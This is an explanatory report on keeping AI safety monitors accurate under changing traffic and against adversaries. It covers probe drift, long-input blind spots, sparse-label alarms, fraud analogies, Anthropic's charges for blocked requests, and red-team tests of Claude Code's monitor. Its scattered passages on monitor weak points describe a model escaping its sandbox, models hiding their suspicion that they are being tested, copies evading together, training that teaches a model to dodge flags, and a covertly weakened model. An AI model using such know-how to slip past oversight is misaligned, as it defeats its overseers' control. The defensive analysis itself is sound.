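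A grader is more useful if it has evidence that the monitor lacked. In Claude Code, a grader working afterwards could read the command results, which the monitor never receives, check what the command changed, and see whether the user complained. It could then tell whether the agent had looked up "job abc123" or invented it. The extra text could also mislead the grader, so the company should plant some cases with known answers and have people check a sample of the outputs it marks harmless.

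## Keeping the monitor accurate as traffic changes

Labels show how well a monitor worked on past events. By the time a company has them, its users may be sending different requests, or the same requests may carry a different risk.

### Two kinds of change

The mix of events can shift while each kind of event stays as risky as before. The risk of a given event can also change, which is concept drift. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, describe both from their work on online payments at Microsoft. They call a change of mix "virtual" drift and a change in risk "real" drift. The examples in the table are invented:

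| | Payments | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Change of mix | Restaurants take a larger share of payments on Saturdays, but each restaurant payment is as risky as on Mondays | A university signs up, so biology questions become more common, but each is as risky as before |
| Concept drift | Thieves start buying a popular phone with stolen cards, so an order for that phone becomes stronger evidence of fraud | A firm connects its agent to a live database, so a command that used to clear test data now destroys customers' records |

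The mix of payments changes often. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) took 92 days of Belgian in-person card payments and trained a classifier on each pair of days to predict which day a payment came from. If the classifier was accurate, the two days had different mixes. The days fell into four groups that closely matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays. A bank that compares Sunday's payments with Friday's will therefore find a change every week. An AI company could use the same test to compare this month's prompts with last month's.

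A monitor can get worse when the mix of traffic changes, even if everything it learned is still true. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary questions and 0.5% of harmless security questions. If security questions grow from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate rises from about 0.055% to 0.095%.

A change of mix can also do no harm, or even help. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts income from American survey data. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. A company can measure a change in inputs without labels, but it needs labels to find out whether the change affects the error rate.

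### How quickly fraud models go stale

The best evidence comes from about 50 million online payments supplied by the payments company Worldline. Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, trained a neural network on two months of payments and tested it over 70 later days. They compared leaving the network unchanged, replacing it with a new one trained on the latest two months, and adjusting it with the newest payments. In every case, labels arrived after seven days.

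| Update | Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision in the top 100 alerts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 0.067 | 20.4% |
| New network every month | 0.065 | 20.2% |
| New network every day | 0.100 | 22.8% |
| Same network, adjusted every month | 0.097 | 23.3% |
| Same network, adjusted every day | 0.102 | 23.2% |

The network that was never updated scored a third lower than the one replaced every day. Its training data was roughly three weeks old at the start of the test and three months old at the end, so a fraud model can lose much of its value within about three months. The loss for investigators was smaller, at two or three fewer frauds in every 100 alerts.

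These results don't show a simple rate of decay. Replacing the network monthly did no better than never updating it, but adjusting it monthly did nearly as well as adjusting it daily. Both monthly methods used labels of about the same age, so label age can't explain the difference between them. The adjusted network may have done better because it kept what it had learned earlier. Adjusting also took much less time, at half a second a day compared with 95 seconds for a new network.

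Retraining may recover only some of the accuracy a monitor loses as traffic changes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fraud detector over four periods. Without updates, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46%. Retrained versions had F1 scores 6.4% to 9.5% higher, but their scores also fell over time. Fraud also became rarer during the test, which lowers both measures even if a detector distinguishes fraud from legitimate payments as well as before. However, the largest drop came as the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop.

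Updating a network every day can also make it forget a kind of fraud it hasn't seen for months, such as one that returns each Christmas. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, measured this by testing updated networks on payments from earlier days. The most precise method, ten networks trained to differ from one another, reached a precision of 26.2% in the top 100 alerts but was prone to forgetting. The researchers preferred ten networks in which only the last layer could change. These reached 25.4% and forgot less.

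The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to mix old payments into the new training data, but European data protection law limits how long a firm may keep them. An AI company that deletes users' conversations after a fixed period has a similar problem, but it can keep artificial examples of old attacks instead.

A model can also adapt without retraining if its inputs include recent fraud rates, such as the rate for each terminal in the Fraud Detection Handbook's simulation. Mao and colleagues include rates for products too, so when thieves turn to a new product, its fraud rate rises and later orders for it score higher. For each subject, an AI monitor could similarly use the share of recent flags that reviewers confirmed as harmful.

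### The population stability index

Because labels arrive late, many companies also watch the scores themselves. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of traffic now with its share in a reference period:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Suppose a monitor's low, middle and high bands used to hold 90%, 9% and 1% of outputs, and now hold 85%, 12% and 3%:

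| Band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 90% | 85% | −0.05 | −0.057 | 0.003 |
| Middle | 9% | 12% | +0.03 | +0.288 | 0.009 |
| High risk | 1% | 3% | +0.02 | +1.099 | 0.022 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.033 |

The index is about 0.03, too small a change to need attention under the rule of thumb. But the riskiest band has tripled. In a service with 10 million outputs a day, a team that reviews this band now has 300,000 outputs to review each day instead of 100,000.

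The index stays low because it multiplies each band's relative growth by the change in its share of all traffic, so a small band can grow a great deal without raising the index much. If the middle band stayed at 9%, the high band would have to grow more than sixfold before the index reached 0.1. A monitor for rare harm therefore needs a separate alarm on the highest band. A band of 100,000 outputs a day varies randomly by only a few hundred, so even a 5% rise would stand out. The company should compare each day with the same day of the week in earlier weeks.

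A larger high band doesn't prove that harm has increased, because a new group of security researchers or a software fault could also enlarge it. The scores can stay steady even while the monitor fails, for example when users find a harmful request that it scores as safe.

### What moves AI traffic

New uses change the mix of traffic, as when nurses start using a chatbot that people had used for essays. Inputs also grow longer as models accept whole books and code repositories. New tools can change the risk of a familiar request, because an agent that gains access to email can leak information it could previously only read.

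A new model release can cause all of these changes at once. Users give the new model harder tasks, it writes in a different style, and it may take actions that earlier models never attempted. For example, a monitor trained on OpenAI's earlier models would have had few examples of the persistence with which the company's long-running model escaped its sandbox.

A monitor that reads text can keep running when the company changes the model, though the company should test it again. A probe needs retraining because its weights apply to one model's activations. Suppose the old model's seventh activation is high when the text is about malware, and the new model's seventh is high when the text is about cooking. A probe with a large weight on that activation would flag recipes. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe won't run at all. A minor update may change the activations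 less, but the company can't assume it will.

The company can reuse its labelled prompts by running them through the new model, recording the activations, and training a new probe on those activations. Labels on the old model's answers are less useful because the new model will write different answers. The new probe also needs a new threshold, since its scores may have a different range.

### Probes that fail on long inputs

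Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini show that a change in prompt length alone can badly affect a probe. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts. They then hid requests for cyberattacks in prompts filled with harmless code. They made ordinary long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Trained on long prompts? | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
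|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | No | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | No | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | No | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | No | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | Yes | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging fails because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each of 200 harmful tokens has a logit of +6 and each harmless token has −4. With 200 harmless tokens, the average is +1 and the probe's score is 0.73. With 899,800 harmless tokens, the average is about −4 and the score is 0.02. Learned weights help less than one might expect, because hundreds of thousands of small weights still add up to a large total.

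Taking the highest-scoring tokens solves this problem, but the longer the prompt, the more likely a harmless token will score high by chance. A probe that used this method wrongly flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. The probe Kramár and colleagues chose averages over ten neighbouring tokens, which smooths out stray scores much as Anthropic's probe does, and then takes the highest result, so a short attack still stands out.

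Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't all fit in the processors' memory. A better design recovered most of the lost recall without that expense. A false positive rate of 1.2% would still be too high for most live services.

Neither repair worked reliably for other changes in traffic. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, and the probe trained on long prompts missed 29%. Language models weren't reliably better with long inputs either. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%. A company should therefore test a monitor separately on each kind of traffic it expects, including input lengths that are still rare.

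### Failures the monitor has never seen

Developers can foresee longer inputs, but not every kind of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for studying unforeseen failures. Existing guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, have already seen most known failures in training, so Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations and deliberately left out seven kinds of failure.

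They also added two detectors of unusual text. One measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations (the Mahalanobis distance). The other measures how poorly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the words (perplexity). The final score is the guard's score plus a weighted score from the detectors. Every threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table gives recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B:

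| Failure | Guard alone | Guard and both detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar failures in the table's first row. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, average recall was 31.3% for the guard and 39.2% with the detectors. Despite this gain, the system still missed most unfamiliar failures, including nearly all of those in three kinds.

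A larger guard also helped, but less efficiently. Among Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard combined with detectors matched or outperformed a guard about 20 times larger used alone. Combining five guards worked slightly worse than using one, because they made much the same mistakes. Training on more kinds of failure helped with some unfamiliar ones, especially scheming and hidden tool use. For most of the others, it made little difference beyond what similar training examples would explain.

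*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an older comparison, also found that specialised filters performed poorly on unfamiliar material. In tests from early 2025, general language models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful did better than the filters then on sale.

Detectors of unusual text can raise many false alarms, because most unusual text is harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, but with the distance detector added, it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 safe Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing recall. A company that launched in Kenya with such a detector would need those examples beforehand, and 7.6% of safe conversations would still be far too many to block. It would be safer to use the detector to choose which conversations people should label.

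### Watching the error rate with few labels

To find out whether a change has done harm, a company has to track the monitor's real error rate. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run every day, will almost certainly give one within a few months. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced tests that a company can check as often as it likes without raising the chance of a false alarm. They test only for substantial increases in the error rate.

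These tests estimate the error rate before launch and the average error rate since. Each estimate has a margin for chance, and the margin on the live rate holds at all times together. The test raises an alarm when:

lowest plausible live error rate > highest plausible original error rate + tolerated increase

With few labels the margins are wide, so the alarm comes late. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, narrow them with a second model that grades unlabelled events. They use the true labels to correct the grader's bias. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

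error rate = grader's rate on unlabelled events + (true rate − grader's rate on labelled events)

Suppose a monitor checks answers for false statements, and a grader marks the monitor wrong on 4% of 15,000 unlabelled answers. On 1,000 answers that experts have labelled, the grader marks it wrong on 4.5%, but the true error rate is 6%. The grader's rate is 1.5 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled answers is 4% plus 1.5 points, or 5.5%. This correction is right on average even with a poor grader, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic. A better grader makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

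The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the method will detect a harmful change by any particular time. If the error rate never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance that the method ever raises an alarm stays below a limit the company chooses. Zhang and colleagues normally set this limit at 25%, which is high for an alarm that might trigger an expensive replacement, but a stricter limit would delay the alarm.

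The new method saved a modest number of labels. In a test on a model that answers questions, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. It therefore saved about 30 labels but needed 7,500 verdicts from the grader. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate test on images, a method that used no true labels raised no alarm.

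Averaging errors over the whole period since launch also makes a change slower to detect. If a monitor has a 5% error rate for 300 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes 75 days to reach 7%, even with perfect labels. A company can restart the calculation every month, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

These methods suit common errors, such as false flags or wrong answers, much better than rare ones, such as missed requests for help with weapons. If one output in 100,000 is harmful, missing every harmful output raises a monitor's overall error rate by only 0.001 percentage points.

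Cao calculates how much delay a limited budget for labels causes. If a company labels every hundredth event and a change comes just after a label, it waits 99 events before it gets any new evidence. For methods that choose when to label only from past labels, the worst-case delay is at least roughly:

delay = ln(A) ÷ h + 1 ÷ b

Here b is the share of events labelled in normal times, and A limits false alarms, so that the chance of one in the first m events is at most m ÷ A. The value h measures how far the new error rate is above the safe limit. If the limit is 5% and the error rate jumps to 10%, h is about 0.021. With A at 10,000 and b at 1%, the delay is then about 446 events to collect evidence plus 100 to wait for a label.

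Cao shows that a company can avoid the wait if the inputs change along with the error rate. A change in inputs triggers intensive labelling, and the method raises an alarm only if the labels show that the error rate has changed. The company still needs a fallback for concept drift that leaves the inputs looking the same. The method can also be expensive, because it required almost every label after a harmless change in inputs. A burst of safe Swahili conversations could therefore use up the whole labelling budget.

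### From alarm to replacement

Companies publish little about how they replace a live monitor, but this evidence suggests a sensible order of work. A company can train and test a new probe before a planned model release, so it doesn't need an alarm for that change. For other changes, it should set separate alarms for the highest score band, the share of flags that reviewers overturn, and traffic from each product, language and range of input lengths. When an alarm goes off, engineers should first rule out a fault, such as a missing input or a monitor that has stopped responding.

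Reviewers should next label a fresh sample of all traffic, with extra cases from the part that changed, and include outputs that the monitor passed. If only the mix of traffic has changed, moving the threshold or adding some harmless examples may be enough. If the same kind of output has become more dangerous, the old labels for it are wrong, and the company should correct or drop them before it trains a new model. Some changes come from people evading the monitor, and those need a faster response.

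*When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the old model keeps scoring drifted traffic until its replacement is live. In the meantime, the company can lower the threshold for the affected traffic or send more of it to a more expensive monitor. The company should test the new model on recent labels and on a fixed set of old failures, to check that it still catches them.

The new model should then run in shadow, scoring live outputs without acting on them, with its threshold set to produce about as many flags as the current model. Reviewers read the outputs that only one of the two flags. Suppose the current model alone flags 1,090 outputs a day, of which five are harmful, and the new model alone flags 1,000, of which twelve are harmful. The new model then catches seven more harmful outputs a day, and the outputs that both flag or both miss don't affect that difference. A difference this small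 could be due to chance on any one day, so the test has to run for longer. The test also can't show how users would react to the new model's refusals.

If the rival monitor does better, the company can let it act on a small share of accounts and then on more. It should decide beforehand what would make it switch back, such as a doubling of overturned flags or slower answers. The old monitor should keep running in shadow, with its threshold saved, so that it can take over at once. Switching back is harder with a probe, because the old probe works only with the old model. If the company has changed the model too, it has to restore the old model and probe together, or rely on a text monitor until it has repaired the new probe.

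## Dealing with opponents who adapt to the monitor

Thieves and attackers change what they send because of the monitor, while most users change it for other reasons. Each refusal can help thieves and attackers decide what to try next.

### Card testing

Criminals who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which cards still work, because some have expired and banks have cancelled others. According to J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?*, they find out by using a program to try each card at a real shop, with a payment of zero or a very small amount. The criminals then sell the cards that work, or use them before the bank cancels them.

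A card tester can learn from every response. An approval shows that the card is good, and a decline may reveal which detail is wrong. Clover's *Protect Ecommerce merchants from card testing fraud* gives the example of a decline that mentions an address mismatch. According to J.P. Morgan, testers move to shops whose decline messages make testing easier.

The monitor's operator learns much less. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains that testers prefer saving a card to an account over making a payment, because a saved card doesn't usually show up on the cardholder's statement. Cardholders can't dispute tests they don't see, and card networks don't label card testing either, so Stripe had to develop its own way of labelling these attempts before it could train a model to detect individual ones.

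At the peak of a wave of attacks between February and August 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Shops pay a network fee for each attempt, and Stripe says a small shop can go bankrupt within hours. Visa put the fraud losses from such attacks at $1.1 billion a year in 2024.

### Making attempts slower and less informative

The most direct defence is to limit attempts. Stripe suggests letting the first payment from an internet address through without a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block programs), then requiring one for each further payment over the next several hours. An honest buyer rarely needs a second attempt, but someone trying 10,000 cards from that address would face 9,999 CAPTCHAs.

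In 2022 Stripe also added dozens of limits on how many requests it would process in a short time. These blocked nearly 40 million tests, only about as many as attackers made in two days at the peak, so other defences must have stopped most of the attacks. One was faster retraining, which let Stripe launch an updated model within an hour instead of a day or two. Stripe reports that half as many attacks got through, with no increase in false positives.

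Shops can also make their refusals less informative. If a bank declines a card that someone has reported lost, Stripe tells the shop to hide the reason and show a general decline message. But a customer who has mistyped the card number needs to know that to correct it, so a shop that hid every reason would lose sales to honest customers.

Delaying the response also slows an opponent's learning. If a shop refuses a suspicious order within seconds, the thief can adjust and try again immediately. If it accepts the order and cancels it two days later, just before shipping, the thief waits two days for each result. This works only while the shop can still undo the purchase, and it doesn't work against card testers, because they only want the approval.

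After a fraudster successfully tests a card, the bank may still have time to replace it. Visa found that, among tested accounts that later suffered fraud, 33% suffered it within five days of the test and the rest suffered it later.

Limits are easier to avoid if each new account starts with a clean record, so firms look for links between accounts. J.P. Morgan recommends identifying devices that try many cards. McKenzie adds that fraud operations often share suppliers, such as mail services and accountants, and that former fraudsters usually go on to commit another fraud. Financial firms keep blacklists for this reason.

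Data from many firms can reveal more. Each shop sees only the attempts made there, while Visa scores every remote payment on its network for signs of testing and shares what it finds. McKenzie says that firms also exchange knowledge informally at private meetings. He thinks data at scale is the one advantage fraudsters can never copy, because they can't reproduce the varied records that legitimate businesses create. By contrast, opponents can often work out fixed rules easily.

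### The theory of strategic classification

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

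Their model is a game with two players. One publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other represents the people, who see the rule and may change their features at a cost. They make a change only if:

cost of the change < gain from acceptance

Suppose that an online marketplace pays new sellers immediately if they have enough good reviews. Dishonest sellers have at most 20 reviews and honest sellers have at least 50. Immediate payment is worth $100 to either kind of seller, and anyone can buy fake reviews. (All these figures are invented.)

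| Reviews required | Price of a fake review | Dishonest seller with 20 reviews | Honest seller with 55 reviews |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 50 | $2 | Buys 30 for $60 and passes | Passes |
| 70 | $2 | Would need 50 for $100, so does not try | Has to buy 15 for $30, or wait |
| 40 | $5 | Would need 20 for $100, so does not try | Passes |

Requiring 50 reviews separates honest sellers from dishonest ones perfectly until the sellers learn about the rule. Raising the requirement to 70 keeps the dishonest sellers out but makes some honest ones pay. Making reviews harder to fake works better, for example by accepting them only from people who bought something. If a fake review costs $5, a requirement of 40 is enough to keep the dishonest sellers out.

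Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little. They point out that some changes would defeat a spammer's purpose, such as removing the malware link from a message written to spread it.

Similarly, an AI attacker can reword the request but still needs the answer to contain the dangerous content. This is an inference from the theory, and it is another reason to score the answer together with the prompt.

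The practical difficulty is knowing the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the reviews, where the cost depends on the value of the features before and after the change. For general costs, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

### When secrecy hurts the firm

A firm could keep its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution". Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, go further and show that secrecy can increase a firm's own errors. They define:

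price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Suppose the marketplace requires 70 reviews but doesn't say so, and sellers conclude from friends' experiences that the number is 68. An honest seller with 55 reviews buys 13 more and fails by two, as does every other honest seller who stops at 68. A dishonest seller with 20 reviews also buys enough to reach 68 and fails, but would have failed even if the marketplace had published the rule. Secrecy therefore keeps out honest sellers without stopping any more dishonest ones.

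Secrecy can also help the decision-maker. If the marketplace had set its requirement at 50, which dishonest sellers can meet, secrecy would help whenever those sellers guessed too low. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to an average of past rules because they can't see the current one. In that setting, hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes.

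These results depend on honest people adapting as well as dishonest ones. Few honest shoppers plan their purchases around a fraud monitor, so a payment firm loses less by hiding its rules than a lender does, since loan applicants are trying to qualify. AI users are probably in between, since many rephrase a request after a refusal.

### Three opponents of an AI monitor

An AI monitor can face a malicious user, an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads, or the monitored model itself. The table, which is an inference from payment practice, compares how well each defence carries over:

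| Payment defence | Malicious user | Outsider who plants instructions | Monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit attempts | Works for each account | Weak, because attempts arrive through many honest users | Stop the agent after repeated blocks |
| Give little reason for a refusal | Works, but honest users suffer too | Little use, because the outsider may never see the refusal | Costly, because an honest agent needs the reason |
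| Delay the response | Works for closing accounts, but not for dangerous answers | Too late once data has left | Too late for irreversible actions |
| Link accounts | Works | Link web pages, files and destinations instead | All copies are already known to be linked |
| Pool data across firms | Share patterns of abuse | Share harmful sources | Share test methods, since other firms' models differ |
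| Ban the offender | Close the account | Block the source | Withdraw or retrain the model |

Of these opponents, the malicious user is most like a card tester. Anthropic already considers more than the current request, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" among the things the company is using to refine its safeguards.

When an outsider plants instructions in material an agent reads, the agent's account belongs to the victim. Closing it would punish the wrong person, like closing the bank account of someone who fell for a scam. It makes more sense to look for the source of the instructions. A web page that contained instructions meant to take over one agent is suspicious when any other agent reads it, just as a payment is riskier at a terminal with many past frauds.

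A company can't ban the monitored model the way it would ban an account, because withdrawing the model stops the service for every honest user. A replacement trained similarly may also behave similarly.

The model's copies also behave alike. Suppose a monitor misses 7% of harmful actions. If 100 unconnected thieves each try something different, about seven will get through. If 100 copies of one model take nearly the same harmful action, the monitor may catch them all or miss them all. The average number missed is the same, but the monitor is far more likely to miss all 100 when they come from copies. The similarity also helps the company, because once it finds a failure in one session, it knows what to look for in all the others.

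A model also learns differently from a thief. Its weights normally stay the same between sessions, so other copies don't learn from a block in one session. But a model can adapt within a session, and further training can change every copy. If a company trains its next model to avoid the monitor's flags, the model may learn to avoid the flags while still causing harm. A company that trains this way needs another monitor, not used in training, to check the result.

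METR, which evaluates AI models, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that they don't always put this suspicion into words. A model's good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

### Charging for blocked requests

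Anthropic has made it more expensive for users to probe some of its safeguards. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a request blocked before the model wrote anything was free and didn't count against the user's rate limit, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The current version of this developer guide says that all blocked requests count against the limit and that some cost money:

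| Reason for the block | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic says the charge for blocked requests is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It charges in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026, but doesn't publish the false positive rates. In these categories, users who have switched on the fallback pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

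The effect of a charge depends on how many attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost of getting one harmful answer is:

cost = charge per attempt ÷ chance of success

If each blocked attempt cost the user one cent and one attack in 100,000 succeeded, an attacker would pay about $1,000 on average for each success. An honest user who was mistakenly blocked 20 times would pay 20 cents. Making the monitor ten times harder to defeat would raise the attacker's cost as much as charging ten times more per block, without raising the cost to honest users.

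A cost of $1,000 may discourage someone who is just curious, but not a well-funded group. Someone using a stolen API key pays nothing. A charge also matters less when people write each attack by hand, because their time costs far more.

Charging for false positives is also unfair to honest users. Anthropic's checks cover web pages and files as well as the user's own words, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block that the user presumably pays for. Still, the charge falls mostly on whoever sends the requests, whereas in card testing the shop under attack pays the fee for each attempt.

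According to the guide, a refusal from Anthropic's API normally names the policy area, such as biology, and gives a short explanation. This tells the user more than a generic card decline does, and it lets an honest developer decide whether to rephrase the request, use another model or appeal.

### Hidden and visible safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic at first tried to reveal much less about one of Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Blocks on biology and cybersecurity were visible. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in a 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That would be 3,000 outputs a day in a service that produces 10 million.

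Anthropic worried about helping other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, though it wrote in its system card that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that it wanted to protect the lead the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

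Researchers, including some who usually support Anthropic, objected strongly. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's earlier safeguards often blocked harmless requests, so users had reason to expect this one to affect more requests than the company said.

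Anthropic reversed the decision within two days of the launch. Its developer account, ClaudeDevs, explained in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that the company could release a hidden safeguard sooner, and make it narrower with very few false positives, because a visible one has to be robust against people probing it. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, but the company warned that keeping the safeguard robust would mean more false positives for a while.

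The dispute was therefore about both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether. Anthropic kept it, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that may trigger a switch to another model.

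Anthropic is right that an opponent who gets no clear signal learns more slowly, and shops show a general decline message for the same reason. But a shopper whose card is declined knows that the payment failed and can use another card. A deliberately weakened answer can be worse for an honest user than a refusal, because a researcher may trust it and spend days on a bad design.

Hiding the safeguard also removes an important source of labels. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had to find these errors itself. Its statement that hidden safeguards have very few false positives may be true, but users had no way to check it. After the change, Anthropic invited users to report mistaken flags through its apps and an appeal form.

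A better compromise is to show users the intervention but keep the details of the classifier private. The user then knows that the answer is missing or comes from a weaker model, but not which feature of the request caused this. Opponents still learn something from each visible block, so limits and charges on repeated attempts remain useful.

### What different attack tests measure

A company can estimate how well its monitor withstands opponents by hiring people to attack it, but tests differ in how much the attackers can adapt:

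| Test | Attacks | Can attackers adapt to the current monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid red-teaming | People look for new methods until their time runs out | Yes |
| Apollo Research's retest of Claude Code | Artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions | Apparently not during the retest |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code | 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each tried ten times | No, because they tuned the attacks on an older model |

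Paid red-teaming is closest to a real attack. Anthropic's tests of its exchange classifiers measured the number of attempts and the hours that successful attackers needed. The main limit of paid red-teaming is that testers stop when the time or money runs out, and a real opponent may have more of both.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week trial of the monitor in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that the attacks in the trial covered data theft, threats to safety and many other failures. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then retested the monitor on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic.

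The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks, the new one would still miss about six of those, plus about two that the old one caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had worked with, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result is good evidence that Anthropic did more than memorise the examples. But it doesn't show the miss rate on the unseen attacks alone, or whether the new version blocked more harmless commands. The comparison also seems to have used the same attacks for both versions, so it doesn't show how the new one would perform against opponents who had studied it. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

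Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions in a study that Anthropic commissioned. With the monitor running, none of the 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 caused irreversible harm to the user, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

This result shows very little about the monitor, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about two of 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

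The attacks were also tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results. They could do harm, since 19.03% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced that to 5.83%, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. But attackers who could practise against Opus 5 and its monitor might find methods that work better against them than those developed on an older model.

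Even for the attacks tested, zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If all the attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4% would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. If repeating a scenario revealed nothing new, only 72 attempts would count, and the rate could be as high as about 4%.

### Opponents who can keep trying

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an opponent who can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an opponent would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, so an opponent who learns from each result may succeed much sooner, while one who repeats a hopeless attack will keep failing.

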